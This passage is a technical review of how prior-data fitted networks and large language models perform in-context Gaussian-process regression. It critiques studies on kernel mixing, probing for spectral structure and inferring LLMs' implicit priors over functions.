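Unlike with a known kernel, the predictive variance depends on the outputs, because they carry information about the unknown length scale. The predictive mean is also no longer a linear function of the outputs.

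In the first row, the plug-in method is overconfident, since its 95 per cent interval contains the next output only 86 per cent of the time. Its excess squared error is 0.04, so comparing squared errors would hardly reveal the overconfidence.

A third example can change the weights considerably. If the outputs at 0 and 1 are both 1, an output of 1 at x = 0.5 raises the probability of the long length scale from 0.69 to 0.80, and an output of 0 lowers it to 0.32. Once the examples make one kernel nearly certain, the plug-in method and the mixture agree.

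### A PFN against the usual approximations

In 2021, Müller and colleagues trained a PFN on such a prior. They used a Matérn 5/2 kernel, which gives rougher functions than the RBF kernel, and gamma priors on the length scale, output scale and noise. The length scale had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Taken literally, the noise prior gives a variance above one millionth in only about one dataset in 750, so the task was mainly to infer the length scale and output scale.

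They compared the PFN with the plug-in method and with NUTS, a Markov chain sampler that drew several parameter settings from the posterior and averaged the resulting predictions. The PFN had a lower log loss than either on as many test datasets as in their fixed-kernel experiment. It was over 200 times as fast as the plug-in method and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as NUTS, excluding the PFN's one-time training. They ran NUTS on a CPU because it was faster there than on a GPU.

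A lower log loss shows that the PFN was closer to the exact prediction, even though nobody had computed that prediction. The entropy term in the log-loss identity is unknown here, but it is the same for every predictor, so the difference between two predictors' average losses equals the difference between their average divergences from the exact distribution.

In the first row of the table, for instance, the plug-in method has an expected log loss of 1.39, while a single normal distribution with the mixture's mean and variance has 1.22. The plug-in method's divergence from the exact mixture must therefore be at least 0.17, and calculating this bound doesn't require the mixture's entropy.

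This argument requires test data from the same prior. On real datasets, a method could have a lower log loss because its errors happen to suit the data. The comparison also only ranks the methods. The PFN was the closest of the three to the exact prediction on average, but it could still be far from it.

An upper limit on that distance would be easy to compute. The simulation records the true parameters of every test dataset, so one can calculate the log loss of a Gaussian process that is given them. This Gaussian process has more information than the exact mixture, so its average loss is at most the mixture's. The PFN's divergence therefore can't exceed its own average loss minus that of the Gaussian process.

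The NUTS baseline may also have been weak. Müller and colleagues describe a setting with 8 warm-up steps and 8 samples, and averaging over eight kernels only coarsely approximates the exact prediction. A long enough run would approach that prediction, which the PFN can't beat on average.

A better benchmark is feasible here because the prior has few parameters. If all input coordinates share one length scale, a sum over a fine grid can replace the integral. For each length scale on the grid, one eigendecomposition of the kernel matrix works for every combination of output scale and noise. A few dozen decompositions per dataset would closely approximate the exact mixture.

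### Nine possible kernels

In 2026, Kang and colleagues chose a prior for which the exact mixture is a sum of nine terms. The length scale is 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and all nine pairs are equally likely. Each input has 16 coordinates, and training contexts contain at most 256 examples.

They report coverage, which is how often the true output fell inside the networks' intervals, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is the integrated squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step from 0 to 1 at the true output, so lower is better. The coverage figures below are for 32 layers.

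| Examples | CRPS, 8 layers | CRPS, 32 layers | 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.590 | 0.901 | 0.942 |
| 512 | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.590 | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| 1,024 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.598 | 0.902 | 0.940 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that depth still helps and that coverage remains reasonable beyond the training range, especially at the 90 and 95 per cent levels. They don't report the exact mixture's score, so the table doesn't show how much improvement is still possible.

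The coverage figures show that the networks' predictions differ from the exact mixture's. Averaged over the prior, the mixture's 50 per cent intervals contain the output exactly half the time. The networks' intervals contain it 59 or 60 per cent of the time, with a standard error of about 0.8 points for 4,096 prompts. Their 95 per cent intervals contain it slightly less than 95 per cent of the time.

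The networks' design can explain this. Kang and colleagues kept the restricted design from their fixed-kernel experiments, in which the predictive mean is linear in the outputs, the predictive variance doesn't depend on them, and the final distribution is always a binned normal. The outputs are the only evidence about the kernel, so such a network can't adjust its variance to the kernel that generated a particular prompt.

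The best prediction that is linear in the outputs is the predictive mean of a single Gaussian process whose covariance is the average over all possible kernels. In the example with two length scales, this process gives a variance of 0.86 for all three pairs of outputs, while the exact variances range from 0.67 to 1.11.

Using one variance for every prompt makes the 50 per cent intervals too wide on average and the 95 per cent intervals too narrow. Suppose the prediction errors have variances of 1, 0.35 and 0.15 under the three length scales, and the network always predicts a variance of 0.5, their average. Its 50, 90 and 95 per cent intervals would then contain the true value 58, 90 and 94 per cent of the time, close to the coverage figures in the table.

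This experiment is therefore weak evidence about inference over kernels. Kang and colleagues suggest how a transformer could perform this inference: one attention head per kernel would compute the mean and variance under that kernel, and another module would compute the kernels' weights. They leave this construction to future work.

### Looking for the kernel inside the network

A network that adapts to an unknown kernel needs some internal record of how fast the function varies. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, looked for one in seven PFNs. Four are released models for tabular data: TabPFN 2.5, TabPFN 3.0, TabICLv2 and TabSwift. Sharma and colleagues trained two smaller ones, VA-PFN and DVA-PFN, on Gaussian processes with random kernels, and the seventh, nanoTabPFN (a small version of TabPFN), only on decision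 trees, whose outputs are constant over regions of the input space and jump at the boundaries.

They looked for frequencies because, by Bochner's theorem, every stationary kernel (one that depends only on the difference between two inputs) corresponds to a spectral density. This density gives the variance of the function at each frequency. A long length scale concentrates the variance at low frequencies.

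The main test used sine waves with random phases and frequencies between 0.5 and 5 cycles per unit. Sharma and colleagues averaged each network's final-layer activations over the query positions and fitted a linear probe to predict the frequency. The probe explained at least 95 per cent of the variance in frequency for all seven networks. For the network trained on decision trees, it explained 95.1 per cent, compared with 9 per cent before training.

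An untrained DVA-PFN gave 18 per cent with a linear probe but at least 99 per cent with a small neural network probe. The information was present even with random weights, and training made it linearly accessible. Sharma and colleagues suggest that any network trained for this kind of regression must learn how fast the target varies, because that determines how far an example's influence should extend. This would explain why training on decision trees was enough.

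The results were weaker for more complicated functions. On sums of two waves, a linear probe on DVA-PFN for both frequencies and both amplitudes explained half the variance, and the amplitudes could not be recovered from TabPFN 2.5. But on draws from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel in five dimensions, a linear probe on TabPFN 2.5 explained 88 per cent of the variance in the characteristic frequency, which is inversely proportional to the length scale.

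### Changing the internal record

To test whether the networks use this information, Sharma and colleagues also ran a network on two contexts, A and B, and copied some of the activations from the run on B into the run on A. The causal effect is 0 if the prediction for A stays as far from the prediction for B as before, and 1 if the two become identical.

They ranked directions in the activations by their correlation with frequency and copied only some of them. In a six-block network trained on decision trees, copying the top 16 of 192 directions had an effect of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions and 0.01 for the 16 least correlated with frequency. In DVA-PFN, copying the top 32 of 128 directions had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.33 for random ones.

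A small subspace therefore drives the predictions, and it must encode the phase or the function's values as well as the frequency. If copying it changed only the frequency of A's sine wave and kept the phase, the resulting wave would on average be as far from B's as the original was, and the causal effect would be about zero.

The comparison with random directions has another weakness. Sharma and colleagues took the ranked directions from a principal component analysis, in which a few components can account for most of the variation. Sixteen random directions out of 192 account for a twelfth of it on average. A comparison with directions that have the same variance but are unrelated to frequency would separate the effect of variance from that of frequency.

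On real datasets, Sharma and colleagues ranked directions by variance alone. In seven of eight pairs of datasets, copying 64 of TabPFN 2.5's 192 directions halfway through the network produced 85 to 95 per cent of the effect of copying all 192. In the eighth pair, it produced 59 per cent. The results were much the same when they shuffled the outputs in the source context. The copied directions evidently carry the influence of the context in general, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that these directions represent a kernel on real data.

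### From activations to an explicit kernel

Sharma and colleagues then froze the weights of DVA-PFN and trained a decoder to turn its activations into a kernel. The decoder divides the frequency range into 50 bins and predicts which bins contain a peak of the spectral density, along with each peak's location and width. They use Bochner's theorem to convert these peaks into a kernel for ordinary Gaussian-process regression.

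A single function isn't enough to fully determine its kernel. The PFN normalises its outputs, so multiplying the kernel by a constant doesn't change the PFN's activations. The decoder therefore gives all peaks equal weight and sets the overall scale from the average squared output.

The next table gives mean squared errors, in thousandths, with 50 examples. The last column is for a Gaussian process built on random waves, with its parameters optimised separately for each dataset.

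| True kernel | Decoded kernel | The PFN itself | Random waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 1.1 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| Periodic | 1.5 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| RBF × periodic | 2.7 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| One spectral peak | 1.3 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Four spectral peaks | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.4 |

The decoded kernel is competitive with the random-wave method and takes about 4 milliseconds per dataset instead of 760. It is much less accurate than a Gaussian process that is given the true kernel family and fits its parameters, which has an error of 0.19 with four peaks.

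These results leave open how much of the kernel inference the PFN does. Replacing its activations with those of an untrained network raised the error in the decoded RBF kernel from 0.006 to 0.519, but Sharma and colleagues did not retrain the decoder on the new activations, so it was bound to do badly. When they trained the same kind of decoder directly on the examples, its best run recovered kernels about as well as the original decoder. The PFN's activations preserve enough information to determine a kernel, but the decoder may have done much of the inference.

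### Mixing or selecting

*Amortized Inference for Gaussian Process Hyperparameters of Structured Kernels* (2023) trains a transformer-based network to output the parameters of a kernel whose structure is given. An ordinary Gaussian process then makes the predictions. Sharma and colleagues found that this method had a lower error than their decoded kernel on four of the five families and the same error on periodic functions, though unlike the decoder it was told the kernel family. The method selects one kernel by design, whereas a PFN has no selection step and its training loss rewards mixing over kernels.

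The result of Müller and colleagues is the best evidence here that PFNs mix kernels. A network that used only the most probable kernel could at best have matched the average loss of an exact plug-in method. But the PFN's lower loss alone doesn't exclude the possibility that it selected a different kernel, such as one with a longer or shorter length scale, that gives better predictions than the most probable one.

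The probe results are compatible with either method, because a network needs information about the length scale whether it mixes or selects. 250 points on a sine wave also leave little uncertainty about the frequency, so the two methods would give nearly the same predictions. The decoder always returns a single kernel, whatever the PFN does. The PFN had a lower error than its decoded kernel on all five families, as expected if it mixes, but the decoder's equal weights could also explain the difference.

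A direct test would be to train an ordinary PFN on a short list of kernels in one or two dimensions and compare its whole predictive distribution with the exact mixture after a few examples. Any single kernel gives a normal distribution, while the mixture is usually skewed or has heavier tails. In the first row of the example with two length scales, the probability of an output below −1 is 4.5 per cent under the mixture and 0.2 per cent under the most probable kernel.

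## Language models given Gaussian-process functions

Unlike a PFN, which learns its prior from the datasets used to train it, a language model learns from text, so any prior it has over functions is unknown. Researchers can give it examples from a Gaussian process with a known kernel and compare its predictions with the exact posterior, although it was not trained to match that posterior. They have also tried to infer the model's implicit prior from its predictions.

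### Functions written as text

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) mainly tested Alibaba's open Qwen-3 language models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For functions of one number, they told the model in the prompt that it was a number predictor, warned it of possible noise and asked for only its best estimate of Y. They then listed 0 to 49 examples as "X: …, Y: …", followed by a new X.

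Each function had one to four input coordinates and came from a Gaussian process with one of two kernels. The squared exponential kernel, also called the RBF kernel, gives very smooth functions. The Matérn ½ kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/ℓ), gives jagged functions that have no defined slope at any point. Akata and colleagues used length scales of 1 and 8 for both kernels and drew inputs uniformly between 0 and 29. They report a variance of 0.001 for both the function values and the noise.

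### Learning curves

Akata and colleagues compared the Qwen models' mean absolute error at different numbers of examples with that of Gaussian-process regression and with the expected error of a nearest-neighbour rule, which repeats the output of the closest example. The Qwen models' errors generally approached those of the Gaussian process and stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The two larger models did better than the 8B model but did not differ significantly from each other. Errors were about as low with four coordinates as with one.

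With the stated variances, however, always answering 0 would give an error of 0.036, and knowing the function exactly would only reduce it to 0.025, because of the noise. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the noise in its example, so its error can't be lower than 0.036. A model that ignored the examples and always answered 0 would therefore match or beat this rule at every context length, and its error would be the same in any number of dimensions. Plotting the error of always answering 0 would have made the curves easier to interpret.

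On functions with a short length scale, the language models had lower errors than the Gaussian process after a few examples. When the predictive distribution is normal, the posterior mean minimizes expected absolute error as well as expected squared error, so either the difference is sampling noise or the Gaussian process had the wrong parameters and only approximated the optimal predictor.

Other model families did worse. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-parameter model occasionally beat the nearest-neighbour rule. Gemma models did better than Llama, and Mistral models did very poorly.

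Voudouris, Akata and Schulz had earlier tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on Matérn functions, giving them up to 199 examples (*Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners*, 2025). Errors were lower for smoother functions, and all models ended with an absolute error below 2. That threshold is lenient. The kernel they give has a variance of 1, so always answering 0 would produce an error of 0.80 to 0.94, depending on the noise.

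### Scoring the answers under different kernels

Akata and colleagues inferred the models' implicit prior using a method from research on human learning. For each prompt, they computed the predictive distribution of a Gaussian process given the same examples. They then took the log density of that distribution at the model's answer and averaged it over all prompts. They repeated this with different kernels to find which one made the answers most likely.

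The main comparison used the squared exponential kernel and three Matérn kernels (½, 1½ and 2½, in order of increasing smoothness). All had a length scale of 8, a variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.001. In one dimension, the answers of all three Qwen models were most likely under Matérn ½, the roughest kernel, and least likely under the squared exponential, even when the functions came from the squared exponential. The Llama and Gemma models gave the same result. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models are biased towards rough functions, whereas people appear to favour smooth ones.

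The score also depends on how wide each predictive distribution is. Suppose two examples are at −1 and 1, and the query is at 0. With the parameters above, the predictive variance is 0.0016 under the squared exponential and 0.126 under Matérn ½. The table gives the score of an answer at several distances from the predictive mean.

| Distance from the mean | Squared exponential | Matérn ½ |
|---|---|---|
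| 0 | 2.29 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 1.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.78 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −74.4 | −0.88 |

Accurate answers score higher under the smooth squared exponential kernel than under Matérn ½, but inaccurate ones score much lower. If nine answers out of ten were exactly at the mean and the tenth was off by 0.5, the average score would be −5.4 under the squared exponential and 0.02 under Matérn ½. For an answer at distance r from the mean, the score is highest when the predictive variance is r². The comparison between kernels therefore partly measures the size of the model's errors.

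The reported scores suggest some very large errors. On squared-exponential functions, the 8B model's average score under the squared exponential with length scale 8 was −6,390, which means the root-mean-square distance of its answers from the mean was about 113 predictive standard deviations. With the stated variances, always answering 0 would have averaged about −1.4 or better. Either a few very wrong answers dominate the average, or the outputs were much larger than stated.

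### The control and the correction

Akata and colleagues tested their method on Gaussian processes with known kernels in place of the language model, and it failed. When a process with a squared-exponential kernel predicted functions drawn from that kernel, its predictions were much more likely under a Matérn ½ kernel than under the squared-exponential one. The same result for a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model's prior is weighted toward rough functions.

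They attribute the failure to the wider predictive distributions of rough kernels, but width alone can't explain it. If the process that made the predictions had the same parameters as the squared-exponential process that scored them, its predictive mean would be at the peak of the squared-exponential density, which is narrower and taller than the rough kernels' densities. By the log-loss identity, random draws from its predictive distribution would also score best under that distribution on average. The two processes must therefore have differed, possibly because some test functions had a length scale of 1 while the scoring kernels had a length scale of 8.

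Akata and colleagues corrected for the differences in width by assuming that each answer contains extra noise of variance τ². They estimated a single τ² from all answers and kernels together, then added it to every predictive variance. In the example with two inputs, setting τ² to 0.01 would raise the score of an answer 0.1 from the mean to 0.88 under the squared exponential and lower it to 0.04 under Matérn ½, reversing the order of the two scores.

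After the correction, the language models' answers were more likely under smoother kernels for some functions. Within the squared-exponential family, the answers remained more likely under shorter length scales, which Akata and colleagues still interpret as a bias towards less predictable functions. But processes with shorter length scales have wider predictive distributions, and adding the same τ² to all of them reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. A model that correctly inferred a length scale of 1 from the examples would also show this pattern, whatever its prior.

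Before the correction, the 8B model's average score was highest at a length scale of 1, but it was still −195, which puts the model's answers about 20 predictive standard deviations from the mean. The most likely kernel in a comparison can therefore still describe the model poorly.

### More input coordinates

With more input coordinates, the answers became most likely under smoother kernels. The table gives the 8B model's scores on squared-exponential functions, without the correction. These scores are the totals reported by Akata and colleagues divided by 19,200, the number of predictions.

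| Coordinates | Matérn ½ | Matérn 1½ | Matérn 2½ | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.51 | −0.11 | −0.55 | −446 |
| 3 | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.52 | −0.37 |
| 4 | −0.88 | −0.83 | −0.81 | −0.75 |

Akata and colleagues suggest that the model's implicit prior adapts towards smoother functions in higher dimensions. The widths of the predictive distributions offer a simpler explanation. In one dimension, the nearest of 49 examples is typically about 0.3 units from the query, so the smooth kernels have very small predictive variances and are penalised heavily for large errors. In four dimensions, it is about 7 units away, and all the variances are much closer to 1. Most errors are then small compared with the predictive standard deviation, so the kernel with the smallest variance, the squared exponential, scores best. Under this kernel, an example one length scale away removes 37 per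 cent of the variance, compared with 14 per cent under Matérn ½.

The four-dimensional scores fit this explanation. At a point far from all examples, an answer of 0 would score −0.92 under any of these kernels, and the reported scores are not much higher. They are also nearly the same for the 8B and 14B models and for smooth and rough functions, so they seem to depend mostly on the scoring kernel.

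### Further training on smooth functions

Akata and colleagues then trained the models further on one-dimensional functions from the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8. They froze the original weights and trained small added matrices in every layer. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce the correct output as text, and the other with reinforcement learning, using a reward that fell as the absolute error grew.

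Plots at 5,000 and 10,000 steps show that both methods moved the 8B model's errors on new functions towards those of the Gaussian process. Akata and colleagues tracked the likelihood scores at 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. They report that the answers generally became more likely under the squared exponential, but that supervised fine-tuning tended to make answers on Matérn ½ functions less likely. The next table gives average scores under squared-exponential kernels after 2,000 steps.

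| Model and test functions | Scoring length scale | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, squared exponential | 1 | −195 | −28 | −64 |
| 8B, squared exponential | 8 | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8B, Matérn ½ | 8 | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14B, squared exponential | 8 | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14B, Matérn ½ | 8 | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Akata and colleagues conclude that both methods shift the models' biases towards the training functions, and that reinforcement learning generalises better while supervised fine-tuning may memorise. The second conclusion has some support, since only supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores on Matérn functions. Supervised fine-tuning also slightly lowered the 14B model's score even under the kernel that generated its training data (the published table lists this change as an increase).

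There is less evidence that training changed the model's prior. After training on functions with a length scale of 8, the 8B model's answers were still far more likely under a length scale of 1. Training on functions with a length scale of 1 instead produced broadly similar results. Smaller errors would raise the scores under every kernel, with the largest increase under the smoothest, even if the model's expectations about functions did not change. Akata and colleagues suggest that a Llama model scored higher after training because its predictions were less noisy.

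### What answers can reveal about a prior

A model's predictions correspond to a prior only if they are consistent with one another. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains this condition using de Finetti's theorem. If the probability a model gives a sequence of observations doesn't depend on their order, its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior. Letting such a model generate extra observations before it predicts should therefore not change its prediction on average.

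They tested this on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. On coin flips, most models passed when they generated half as many flips as they had seen, but failures were more common when they generated twice as many. On normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Newer models may be more consistent, but the Qwen study did not test this.

Single predictions do not determine the prior, even for a consistent model. For example, the probability of heads on the first flip is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin that always lands on the same unknown side. Falck and colleagues point out that sequences of predictions can distinguish such cases.

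Kernels raise the same problem. Suppose the only example is (0, 1), with negligible noise, and a model predicts 0.6 at x = 1. A squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.99 and a Matérn ½ kernel with length scale 1.96 both give this mean, but at x = 2 their means are 0.13 and 0.36. Querying the model at increasing distances from a single example would therefore trace the shape of the kernel. If the model mixes several kernels of equal variance, the curve would be their average under the prior, because one output carries no information about the length scale. With 49 examples, many priors give nearly the same predictions.

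In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) inferred kernels from whole sets of people's predictions. They first tested their method on predictions simulated with a known kernel, which differed from the kernel that generated the data. With one set of 20 predictions, the method recovered only the rapidly varying part of the known kernel, but with several sets it also recovered the slowly varying part. Scoring each answer separately, as Akata and colleagues did, ignores the correlations between answers that make this recovery possible.

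Wilson and colleagues assume that each answer is a random draw from the learner's posterior. A language model asked for its best estimate may instead give something like the mean or the most probable value. Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing between these interpretations in *LLM Processes* by computing the probability of each possible string of digits, which gives a full predictive distribution. With this method, Mixtral-8×7B had a lower log loss than a fitted RBF Gaussian process on 10 of 12 functions, such as sine waves and quadratics. The Gaussian process was not the Bayes-optimal benchmark, because the functions were not drawn from it.

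Requeima and colleagues also found that listing the examples in order of distance from the query improved predictions, although the order carries no information about the function. Predictions got worse when the outputs were negative or covered a wider range. A language model's errors can therefore come from how it handles numbers as text, and a kernel fitted to its answers would reflect these effects.

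An inferred prior can be tested by checking whether it predicts how the model learns from examples. *AutoElicit* (2024) fits linear models to a language model's answers, using answers given without examples to estimate the prior and answers given after 25 examples to estimate the posterior. If the language model is Bayesian, updating the estimated prior on the same 25 examples should give the estimated posterior. A similar test for Gaussian processes could infer a kernel from the model's answers after one example and use it to predict the answers after ten.

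When researchers train a transformer on a known prior, any gap between its predictions and the exact posterior is something the network failed to learn. A language model that was exactly Bayesian under a different prior would also predict less accurately than the Gaussian process that generated the functions. Researchers therefore can't tell from a language model's error curve whether it has a different prior or uses the examples poorly.
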